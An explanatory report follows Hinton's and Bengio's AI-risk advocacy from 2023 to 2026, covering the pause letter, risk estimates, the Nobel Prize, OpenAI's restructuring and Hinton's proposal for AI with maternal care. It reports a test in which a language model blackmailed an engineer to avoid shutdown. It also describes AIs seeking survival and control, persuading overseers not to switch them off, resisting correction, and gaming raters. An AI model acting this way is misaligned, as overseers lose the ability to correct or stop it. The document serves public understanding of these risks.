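# What Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other 2023 converts to AI risk concern did next, 2023 to 2026

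## Who changed their minds in 2023, and what did they then say?

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). In spring 2023 both said publicly that they had underestimated the dangers of the technology they helped create, and both have campaigned for safeguards since. They are the best known of the 2023 converts, researchers who said publicly that year that they had come to take catastrophic AI risk much more seriously.

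### Two careers in neural networks

By early 2023 Hinton, then 75, had worked for about fifty years on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. He was a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and a vice president and engineering fellow at Google. In 1986 he co-authored "Learning representations by back-propagating errors", which Carrier Management (2023) counts among the milestones of the field. Back-propagation trains a network by comparing its answer with the right one, working backwards to find how much each connection added to the error, and adjusting every connection a little to shrink the error. In 2012 Hinton and two students at Toronto built a network that learned to recognise objects in photographs. Allyn (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' sounds alarm about potential dangers of AI*, traced tools such as medical scan readers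 and ChatGPT back to that result.

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, did his best-known early work on language. Words combine in too many ways to train a computer on every combination. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), Bengio addressed this by representing the meaning of words mathematically, so that a network can recognize when two phrases express the same idea in different words. He later worked on attention, a technique for weighing which parts of a text matter at each step, which led to the transformer design used in today's chatbots. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and journalists often call the three the "godfathers" of AI.

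Both men were concerned about harms from AI before 2023. Bengio had helped to launch the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, in 2017 and 2018. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a post from August 2023, he recalled reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, following its argument about losing control of machines, and carrying on as before because the problem seemed far off. Hinton had long detested autonomous weapons, but he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". He said he was shaken by a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, and by the thought that digital networks might be a better form of intelligence than brains. Bengio changed his mind over the winter after ChatGPT's release in November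 2022, as that system and then GPT-4 turned out far more capable than he had expected.

### What they feared

The most obvious danger is misuse. In the spring of 2023 Bengio wrote mostly about political disinformation, but in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post of 22 May, he considered someone who wants to kill on a large scale. A nuclear bomb takes great wealth and expertise to build and destroys one city or region, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can copy software. He also noted that users had needed only a few months to find ways around OpenAI's safeguards on ChatGPT.

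Concentration of power is a separate worry because it can arise even when an AI does exactly what its owner wants. Bengio argued that if a handful of people, companies or countries hold the most capable systems, voters, competitors and rival states lose their means of checking those owners.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It would start from misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The argument concerns agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps to reach a goal rather than only answering questions. An agent has to break its goal into subgoals, and some subgoals, such as staying switched on or gaining more control, help with almost any goal. Hinton illustrated the pursuit of control with a baby who repeatedly drops a spoon from a highchair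 to see whether its mother will pick it up. An agent that far exceeded people at planning and persuasion might be more successful at gaining control.

Bengio gave the example of an AI that is told to fix the climate and designs a virus to reduce the human population. That sounds far-fetched, and his comparison with corporations is more persuasive. Society wants companies to make useful goods but gives them the cruder goal of making a profit within the law. Managers then find loopholes or lobby to change the law. The gap between what society wanted and what it gets widens as a company becomes more powerful.

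All of this was conditional. Bengio wrote that the language models of 2023 had little or no agency, although hobbyists had already used a program called Auto-GPT to make ChatGPT pursue goals on the internet. He also granted that a dangerous AI might be possible but never built, but replied that nobody yet knew how to align such a system, and that even a method for building safe AI would not stop someone else from using an unsafe one.

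### The letter that Hinton would not sign

On 29 March 2023 Bengio signed "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to pause quickly, according to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). About 1,100 people had signed by then. A year later the total was more than 30,000, according to Aguirre (2024) in *The Pause Letter*.

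Bengio explained his position in an April post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He thought the hope of slowing the companies was "slim", but he wanted a public debate and time for legislators to catch up with a commercial race that had favoured the least cautious firms since ChatGPT. The post is milder than his later reputation suggests. He denied that GPT-4 would become autonomous, distanced himself from much of the writing on existential risk, and said that harm to people alive today was far more tangible. He called misuse of the tools both very dangerous and likely, and said that nobody could rule out loss of control.

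Hinton did not sign. He told CNN that "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't" (Korn, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*). In the same interview, he said it is very hard to verify whether anyone has really stopped (BigDATAwire, 2023). At a conference that week, he also cited competition between companies, saying that nobody living under capitalism can stop Google from competing with Microsoft (summarised in Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

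Hinton and Bengio disagreed about whether a pause could happen, but hardly at all about the danger. Bengio compared the letter to climate activism, where every step helps even if the total falls short. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country that cuts its carbon emissions helps whatever its neighbours do, while a laboratory that stops may hand the lead to a less careful one. Hinton's objection also has a limit, which he pointed out himself. He told the same conference that an AI takeover would be bad for every country, so they ought to be able to cooperate on that one threat.

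### Hinton leaves Google, and both sign one sentence

Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023 through an interview in the New York Times. The same day, he objected to the suggestion that he had left to criticise the company. Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduces his tweet, which said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". He gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving: technical work had become harder at his age, his praise of Google would be more credible from outside, and people who work for an organisation censor themselves even when nobody asks them to.

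That last reason may affect how to read his earlier remarks. On 25 March, while still at Google, he had told CBS only that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, just after remarks about President Putin and autonomous weapons. The transcript *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* records the exchange. Six weeks later he spoke of "a significant chance". Some of the difference could be a real change of view, since he was plainly still working out the question.

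Hinton told CNN, "I don't have a solution at present." The closest he came to proposing one was in a tweet of 5 May, quoted in Fortune (2023), which said that development should continue but that people should put "comparable resources" into safety. The same week, he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic".

At the end of May, Hinton and Bengio both signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also signed, Fortune (2023) reported. The statement proposed no measures, which is probably why Hinton, who had called a pause unrealistic, Bengio, who had asked for one, and Altman, whose company the pause was aimed at, could all sign it. Bengio was more specific in interviews that week, asking governments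 to register companies that build systems like ChatGPT in order to track their work.

### Bengio's posts, May to August

While Hinton gave interviews, Bengio worked out his position on his blog. In *AI Scientists*, of 7 May, he proposed building AI that forms theories about the world but has no goals and takes no actions, and suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless their makers could prove them safe. He admitted that the proposal did not address the political problem, because others could still build dangerous systems. He later founded an organisation, LawZero, to pursue research that developed from the proposal.

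The 22 May post on rogue AI argues step by step that advanced AI could be dangerous. Brains are biological machines, so machines can in principle match them. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could copy itself and pool what all the copies learn. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. An autonomous superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks) is therefore possible, and it would be dangerous unless its goals reliably included human well-being. Few AI researchers would reject the premise about brains. The dispute is mostly about how soon the rest could happen and how hard alignment would be.

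On 24 June came *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a long dialogue with an imagined sceptic. Bengio declined to give a probability of disaster and offered a way to calculate one. It has four statements, all on the assumption that regulation does not change in any relevant way:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
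- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The square bracket is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. If every probability is one half, the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19 per cent. Lowering only P(A) to one in ten brings the risk under 4 per cent, so different views on timing alone can explain much of the disagreement between worried and unworried researchers.

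The formula also explains Bengio's remedies. B and C each need only one reckless or malicious person, so their probability depends on how many people can access the system. He reasoned that cutting that number by a factor of a thousand would cut the overall risk by almost as much. He therefore asked for monitoring, audits, tests of what systems can do, and licensing, which would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain AI systems. He also wanted developers to keep the code and parameters of the most powerful general systems private. Ideally, international bodies would develop those systems under treaties with "real teeth".

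Bengio's imagined sceptic objected that restricting access would weaken the defence, since many good AIs in many hands are the best protection against a bad one. Bengio agreed about AIs that are demonstrably safe. But he feared a sudden jump, in which one group finds an improved algorithm and for a while has a system far ahead of everyone else's. His answer depends on that assumption, because if progress is gradual, defenders have systems about as good as the attackers' and the case for restricting access is weaker. Bengio himself said that slow growth would give society a chance to adapt.

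After testifying to the US Senate in July, Bengio published a more personal post on 12 August. He denied having said that he felt "lost" over his life's work, as a BBC headline had reported, but described how painful it was to question that work. He called one conclusion critically important: "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable". He also retold a story from 1939 about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi thought being cautious meant playing down a 10 per cent possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Bengio thought scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but that decision-makers should act more like Szilard.

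That autumn Hinton and Bengio were among the co-authors of a paper called "Managing AI Risks", which the journal *Science* later published.

### How firm were the numbers?

Hinton was not very confident in his 50 per cent figure, which he gave after telling Lazarus that he did not want to give a number. He was applying a rule, which he credited to Pascal, that someone who faces two alternatives and understands very little should give each an even chance. The figure therefore reflects ignorance, though newspapers might easily take it for a forecast. It also depends on how one counts the alternatives. If "humanity survives" were split into two outcomes, the same rule would give each of the three a third. In October he was still telling CBS that his main message was "enormous uncertainty", according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI*.

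The time estimates are also less precise than they sound. In March Hinton said he used to expect general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and in May he said he used to expect AI more intelligent than people in 30 to 50 years. Bengio gave the same range, 5 to 20 years, for superhuman AI in June and for human-level AI in August, with slightly different confidence. He may have seen little gap between the two, since he believed a machine with human-level abilities would surpass people almost automatically. Both men had clearly come to expect advanced AI much sooner, but the exact years deserve less weight.

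| Position in 2023 | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | "Not inconceivable" (March); to Lazarus in May, no estimate of his own, but 50% as a rule for the ignorant | No number in his posts of April to August; a formula for readers to fill in (June) |
| Time to human-level AI | General-purpose AI in "20 years or less" (March); to Allyn in May, "maybe only five years" to AI more intelligent than people | 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence (August) |
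| Proposed remedy | Continue development, with comparable resources for safety; no pause | A six-month pause (March); then licensing, audits, limits on access, treaties, and AI without goals |
| What he said he did not know | Whether the control problem has a solution; what regulation should look like | How to make an AI agent controllable; whether some unseen obstacle still stands in the way of superhuman AI |

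## How did Hinton use the Nobel Prize?

In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton University. He had been warning the public about AI for almost eighteen months and expected the prize to help. Shortly before the ceremony he said, "It will make people take me more seriously," according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows*.

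### What the prize honoured

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited John Hopfield and Hinton for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Their work goes back to the 1980s and uses ideas from statistical physics, the study of systems with many similar parts.

A Hopfield network is a set of units that are either on or off, joined by connections of different strengths. Each pattern of on and off units has a number called its energy, and training sets the strengths so that the stored images have low energy. Given a damaged image, the network switches units one at a time, lowering the energy each time, until it reaches the stored image most like the damaged one.

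In 1983 Hinton and Terry Sejnowski, a former student of Hopfield's, turned this into the Boltzmann machine, which can learn what typically appears in its data. They added hidden units, which represent the causes behind an image, and made the switching partly random so that the network could escape from a poor answer. In the first phase of learning, the network receives real images, and each connection between two units that are on together becomes slightly stronger. In the second, it runs without input and generates images, and each such connection becomes slightly weaker. Overall, each connection changes in proportion to how often its two units are on together in the first phase, minus how often they are in the second. The changes therefore shrink as the generated images come to resemble real ones.

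Hinton explained all this without equations in his Nobel lecture on 8 December, which The Singju Post transcribed. The lecture contains no warning about AI. He said Boltzmann machines were "much too slow". A simplified version helped several laboratories train deep networks between 2006 and 2011, but researchers then found other methods and dropped it. He called the machines "historical enzymes" because they had made a change possible and nobody needed them afterwards.

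### From the first phone call to the banquet

Hinton used the attention from the Nobel Prize to call for more research on AI safety. In a phone interview on the day of the announcement, which appears on the Nobel Prize website's page *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said everyone knows the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, but he had no similarly simple recipe for keeping control of AI. He wanted governments to force the big companies to spend much more of their resources on safety research. At a press conference later that day, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*, he added that many of the best young researchers should work on safety, and that governments should make large companies provide the computing facilities they need.

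In 2023 Hinton had wanted "comparable resources" to go to safety. He now wanted this to be compulsory, though he still named no amount. The frontier AI laws that California and New York later passed require developers to publish safety plans but set no minimum for research.

The press conference is better remembered for Hinton's remark that he was "particularly proud" that "one of my students fired Sam Altman". He meant Ilya Sutskever, who had worked with him on the 2012 image network, later co-founded OpenAI, and helped lead the board members who briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Asked to explain, Hinton said that OpenAI had set out to develop artificial general intelligence and ensure that it was safe, but that Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits". ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment* reported OpenAI's reply that it was proud of delivering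 "the most capable and safest AI systems". An hour after the press conference, Hinton was at a party at Google's headquarters, which Sutskever also attended. Hinton has been noticeably gentler with Google, although it was also selling AI in a race with OpenAI.

His short speech at the Nobel banquet on 10 December, which BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* prints in full, sorted the dangers of AI by how soon they would arrive. Some were already present: divisive echo chambers, mass surveillance by authoritarian governments, and phishing by criminals. In the near future he expected AI to help people create "terrible new viruses" and weapons that decide by themselves whom to kill. He asked governments and international organisations to give all of these "urgent and forceful attention". The longer-term danger was the creation of digital beings more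 intelligent than people, and he asked for research on how to prevent them from wanting to take control. He also criticised companies in general, saying there was now evidence that those motivated by short-term profits would not put safety first. He did not say what the evidence was, though his comments in October suggest he may have had OpenAI in mind.

Hinton told BetaKit in October that the Nobel committee had recognised his safety advocacy as well as his research. The citation does not support this. The closest support at the ceremony was a remark by Ellen Moons, who chaired the physics committee, that everyone shares responsibility for ensuring AI is used safely and ethically.

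Asked at a question-and-answer session in Stockholm what responsible regulation would look like, Hinton said that scientists must first agree on how to fix the problem and then get politicians to act, and that "we haven't finished the first thing yet" (University of Toronto, *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate*). He could still consistently call for urgent action, because governments can pay for research, or make companies pay for it, before anyone knows the solution. Detailed safety rules are harder to write at that stage, which may be why he rarely proposed any.

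Hinton gave his half of the 11 million Swedish kronor prize to causes other than AI risk. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he said he had given half of his share to an organisation that trains people in Canada's Indigenous communities to produce safe drinking water. He and Sejnowski had agreed in the 1980s to split any Nobel Prize that only one of them won. Sejnowski declined the money, so the other half of Hinton's share funded an award in Sejnowski's name for young researchers with "crazy theories of how the brain works".

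### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

Hinton's most specific campaign after the prize was against OpenAI's plan to change its legal structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and was entitled to its profits above a cap. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The new corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

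Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owned a rival, was already suing to stop the conversion. On 29 December, the youth-led advocacy group Encode filed an amicus brief, a submission by an outsider to a case, asking the federal court in Oakland to block the plan. In a supporting statement in the release from Encode (2024), Hinton said that OpenAI had received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others.

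Musk's lawsuit failed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused a preliminary injunction in March 2025, and the case went to a three-week trial in spring 2026. The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because the verdict was about the filing deadline, it did not decide whether the founders' communications had created a charitable trust that Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman then violated, as Musk's side had argued, according to Fortune (2026).

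The second attempt was an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which Hinton signed in April 2025. A coalition of former OpenAI employees, lawyers and advocacy groups called Not For Private Gain (2025) organised it. The signatories, who did not include Bengio, asked the two officials to demand an explanation from OpenAI and to stop the restructuring from going ahead as planned.

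The signatories argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Its directors owed a duty to the public, which the attorneys general could enforce because they supervise charities. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue. The signatories therefore thought that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control, and they compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. Value the Markets' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* quotes Hinton, who liked OpenAI's mission, as wanting the company to "execute that mission instead of enriching their investors".

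OpenAI had a serious counterargument. It said in court filings that its unusual structure made it harder to attract investors and skilled staff, since every significant competitor could offer conventional shares. If it could not raise money, it would not be at the frontier, and its safety commitments would protect nobody. In a statement to Fortune (2025), it also said that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that Anthropic and xAI already had the structure it wanted. The statement did not address the critics' complaint, which was about who would control the company rather than whether the nonprofit would survive.

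On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Not For Private Gain called this possibly "a step in the right direction" but asked for details. In August Hinton joined more than 100 signatories of another letter, which asked OpenAI to be more open about its plans (Encode, 2025). The restructuring went through on 28 October, after the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. The table draws on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

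| | Structure from 2019 | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Full control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Can halt a model's release on safety grounds; appoints directors and can dismiss them |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
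| Promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% by press reports, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9 to 19% by press reports | 26%, plus more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

The campaigners got more than OpenAI had first offered and much less than they had asked for. The power to halt a release could matter a great deal, but only if the directors are willing to use it. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to restrain.

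Hinton probably had little influence on this, though it is impossible to measure. The attorneys general had legal power over OpenAI, Musk's lawsuit was pending, and more than 50 leaders of California nonprofits had filed a separate petition. The prize brought attention. Obsolete's headline, *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, mentioned the laureates but not the law professors, who knew far more about charities. The other two laureates, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, are economists.

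### Jobs, inequality and weapons

Hinton was already giving public lectures on AI risk before the prize. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he warned of deepfakes, substantial job losses, large-scale surveillance, autonomous weapons and a superintelligence taking over, Cherwell reported. After the prize, his message stayed much the same and demand for it grew. He filled the University of Toronto's Convocation Hall during the city's first Tech Week in 2025, arguing that language models really understand language and that AI could threaten humanity's existence (University of Toronto, *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*). In September 2026 he addressed a briefing for US senators led by Bernie Sanders (photograph in KUAR, *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed*, 2026), and in November he spoke to European Union leaders.

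Sanders was a natural host for Hinton, who argues that AI raises productivity but that company owners keep most of the extra income, while the workers it replaces lose theirs. In his Stockholm interview, Hinton put this first among the short-term risks, ahead of election fakes and cyber-attacks, and admitted that it was "not clear what to do". In his banquet speech four days later, he did not list job losses among the dangers. He said only that higher productivity would be wonderful "if the benefits of the increased productivity can be shared equally".

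He has made one concrete proposal on inequality. In May 2024 he told the BBC that he had advised officials in Downing Street to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The British government did not take it up. By September 2025 he had doubts about the idea. He told the Financial Times that a basic income would not deal with the dignity people get from work. He also said that AI would "make a few people much richer and most people poorer", and blamed the capitalist system for this rather than the technology. He offered no other policy, though in a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* he sensibly advised young people to get a broad education with plenty of mathematics and science.

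Hinton has been clearer about which military uses of AI he opposes than about how to stop them. In the same 2024 interview, he told the BBC that he wanted something like the Geneva Conventions for military AI, but did not expect it until after "very nasty things" had happened. No such treaty exists. After the prize, organisers invited him to a webinar with Nobel Peace laureates on whether AI should decide when to launch nuclear weapons. "I think it's a bad idea," he said. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of that decision.

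His new standing also drew him into politics beyond AI. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a June 2026 interview in Scientific American, he said that American science was in a "dire state" because President Trump was doing everything he could to undermine it, and called for an end to attacks on universities and to barriers against foreign scientists. Criticising Trump and appearing beside Sanders may make Hinton less persuasive to Republicans, whose votes any federal AI law needs.

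### The man who raises the alarm

Hinton has said that he is too old for new technical work and that his role is to raise the alarm. This is the main difference between his role and Bengio's. Bengio, who is sixteen years younger, chairs an international scientific report and has founded a laboratory to build a safer kind of AI, both of which require him to defend a detailed position over years. Hinton mostly makes brief contributions, such as signing a statement, providing a quote for a press release or speaking at an event.

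Hinton leaves most of the research to others and uses his fame to draw attention to them. At the University of Toronto he advises the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, and he singles out two of its safety researchers, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud. He says Grosse convinced him to go public in 2023. Hinton can be blunt because he has no laboratory to fund and no government to keep on good terms with. But because he leaves the research to others, his proposals often leave out the hard choices, such as how much companies should spend on safety and who would check. He does have one idea of his own, for making machines care about people.

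### Does the prize make him an authority?

One objection to Hinton's use of the prize is that he won it for work on neural networks, but audiences hear "Nobel laureate" and also trust him on economics, law and forecasting, where he knows no more than they do. Hinton himself is modest about his credentials. When the caller told him he had won, his first thought was "I don't do physics", and he describes himself as really a psychologist trying to understand the brain.

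The best evidence for it is a forecast Hinton made at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff and not yet looked down. Ten years later, hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 of them, 55 per cent more than in 2016, and that they were using AI to sharpen images, take measurements and flag possible abnormalities.

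Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This fairly explains part of the mistake, since radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, and a machine could read every scan better than they do without replacing them. But his advice had been about the profession, and anyone who followed it would have made a shortage of doctors worse. He had predicted what would happen to a job from what a machine would be able to do, without considering what else the job involved or how hospitals, insurers and regulators would respond.

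Hinton reasons the same way on a larger scale when he warns of mass unemployment, and the radiology forecast is a good reason to discount those warnings somewhat, but not to dismiss them. AI in 2026 can do a much larger share of many jobs than the image software of 2016 could do of a radiologist's, and one bad forecast is a small sample. He also erred in the opposite direction for most of his career, when he thought superintelligence was too far off to worry about. The two errors suggest that his dates are unreliable, but don't clearly show whether they tend to be too early or too late.

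Hinton's warning about loss of control depends less on his forecasting record, because he is pointing out an unsolved problem. In Stockholm he said that anybody who was sure it would all be fine was crazy, and so was anybody who was sure that AI would take over. After fifty years of work on neural networks, he is well placed to say how little anyone understands about what goes on inside them. But his Nobel does not settle whether language models understand what they are saying. In the first phone call he hoped the prize would make him "more credible" when he says they do, which many linguists deny. He was still arguing the point in May 2026, when his talk at a summit in New York set off a dispute among cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of being or a tool for prediction, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

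Hinton seems to treat his own estimates as rough. When asked in Stockholm how long it would be before AI outsmarted people, he said there was a 50% chance it would happen in five to twenty years. He then remembered that he had given the same estimate a year earlier and changed it to four to nineteen years.

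## Could machines be made to care for people, as Hinton proposes?

Hinton proposes keeping people safe by building AI that cares about them as a mother cares about her baby. He presented the idea in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He bases the proposal on his belief that people will not be able to control digital systems for long, because those systems can learn in a way that brains cannot.

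### Why digital systems might overtake people

A neural network's knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Digital computers store those numbers exactly, so the same network can run on many machines. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) called such a model "immortal" because it can outlive any piece of hardware. Brains use far less energy, but each brain's connections suit only its own neurons, so nobody can copy what a person knows into another brain, and much of it dies with them.

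Copying also speeds up learning. A developer can run 1,000 copies of a network and give each one a different part of the data. Each copy calculates how it would adjust every weight to learn from its part. The copies then average these adjustments and all make the same change, so they stay identical and each benefits from all 1,000 parts. Hinton called the procedure "very democratic" in a clip on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

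People share what they know mostly by talking. In the July 2025 interview that Digital Watch transcribed, Hinton said that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while copies of a network with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits. One trillion bits equals ten billion sentences, which would take a person almost 1,600 years to say at one sentence every five seconds, without sleeping.

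This comparison overstates the advantage because it counts the bits passed between learners, not what they learn from them. Many of the trillion adjustments are tiny or redundant, while a well-informed listener can learn a great deal from a short sentence. One person can also write a book that millions read, and children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs. But a thousand copies of a network can come close to merging their skills overnight, which a thousand surgeons cannot do. Hinton also argues, in the abstract for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, that back-propagation works much better at large scale than any learning method yet found for brain-like hardware. He concludes that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation. That seems right, but it doesn't show when superintelligence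 might arrive, or that planning or judgement will improve as fast as knowledge.

Knowing more than people would not by itself make a machine dangerous, so Hinton also argues that survival and control are useful subgoals for almost any agent. Nobody needs to build in a survival instinct, he said, because "it would be figured out by them". He was still making the point in September 2026, when he said that the main concern of today's systems "is not our well-being" but whatever goal people give them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

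Hinton's favourite evidence is a test in which a language model threatened to reveal an invented engineer's affair to avoid being switched off. He explained that the model had both learned blackmail from text on the internet and worked out that blackmail would keep it running. Better training data might prevent the imitation, and Hinton recommends keeping material such as serial killers' diaries out of early training. But it would do much less to stop a system that reasons from its goal that it must preserve itself.

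### The mother and the baby

Hinton says the heads of technology companies imagine superintelligent AI as a brilliant assistant that takes their orders, which he thinks is hopeless. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports that he said at Ai4 that such a system might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He doesn't trust an off switch either. In a late 2025 interview, TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he imagined a system that could only talk. It would persuade whoever held the switch that turning it off would cut the electricity and starve the world.

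He therefore looked for cases where something less intelligent controls something much more intelligent, and found only one, a baby controlling its mother. Exponential's *Beyond Doom with AI* quotes him explaining that this works because instincts, hormones and social pressure make mothers care. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying. Hinton wants developers to build something equivalent into AI, so that it cares more about people than about itself.

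A baby can get food and comfort, but it doesn't choose where the family lives, so "control" is a strong word for what it does. The analogy shows at most how something that makes the big decisions could look after people well. Hinton accepts this, telling TMTPost, "We're the babies."

One worry about the proposal is that a superintelligent system could rewrite its own code and delete its concern for people. Hinton replied that it would not want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts turned off because the baby would suffer. The reasoning resembles that behind the survival subgoal. An agent has a reason to keep whatever goal it has, since it will achieve less of that goal if it stops pursuing it. If the goal is people's welfare, the agent has a reason to protect its concern for them.

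But this would also protect mistakes, because a system with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people would have the same reason to resist correction. Hinton likes to say that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother", a line that TechCentral.ie's *Geoffrey Hinton* (April 2026) repeats. He means it as an argument for making AI like a mother, but it also implies that developers would have to get the system's concern for people right before the system became too capable for them to change.

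Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to build machines that care for people. He told the Ai4 audience that the technical route was unclear, and told TMTPost that he had held the view for only a few months, that others had thought of it before, and that he hadn't read all their work. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes a November 2025 interview in which he was asked whether research on the proposal had begun. "Not really," he said, adding that it was the only way he could see at present for people to coexist with a superintelligence that has its own intentions.

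### Why rival countries might work on it together

Hinton still thought, as he had in 2023, that countries could cooperate on preventing an AI takeover, though not on cyberattacks, fake videos or autonomous weapons, which they use against each other. In July 2025, a month before Ai4, he had called for international research institutes to work out how to train benevolent AI. He later told TMTPost that rival countries could do this by having their own institutes test methods on their most capable systems and share which ones worked, without revealing how the systems were built. He did not expect the United States to join under President Trump, and suggested that some European countries, Singapore, South Korea and perhaps China could start.

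The plan depends on Hinton's claim that making AI care and making it smarter are more or less separate problems. The claim is doubtful for the methods developers use now. Training on human ratings was partly meant to make language models better behaved, but it also made them far more useful as products. If a method for instilling care had the same effect, a country that shared it would help its competitors, though it might still think sharing it was worthwhile.

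### What the critics say

The hardest problem is that nobody has a training method that reliably produces concern for people. Developers can reward a model for kind answers, but it might earn those rewards either by caring about the user or by learning what raters like. The two look the same until kindness conflicts with the model's other goals and nobody is rating it. The philosopher Paul Thagard makes a more basic objection, that machines lack the biology behind caring, which the TechCentral.ie article takes up. The best reply is that people's safety depends on what a system does, so it would be enough if it reliably put their welfare first, whatever it felt, though developers would still need a way to train it to do that.

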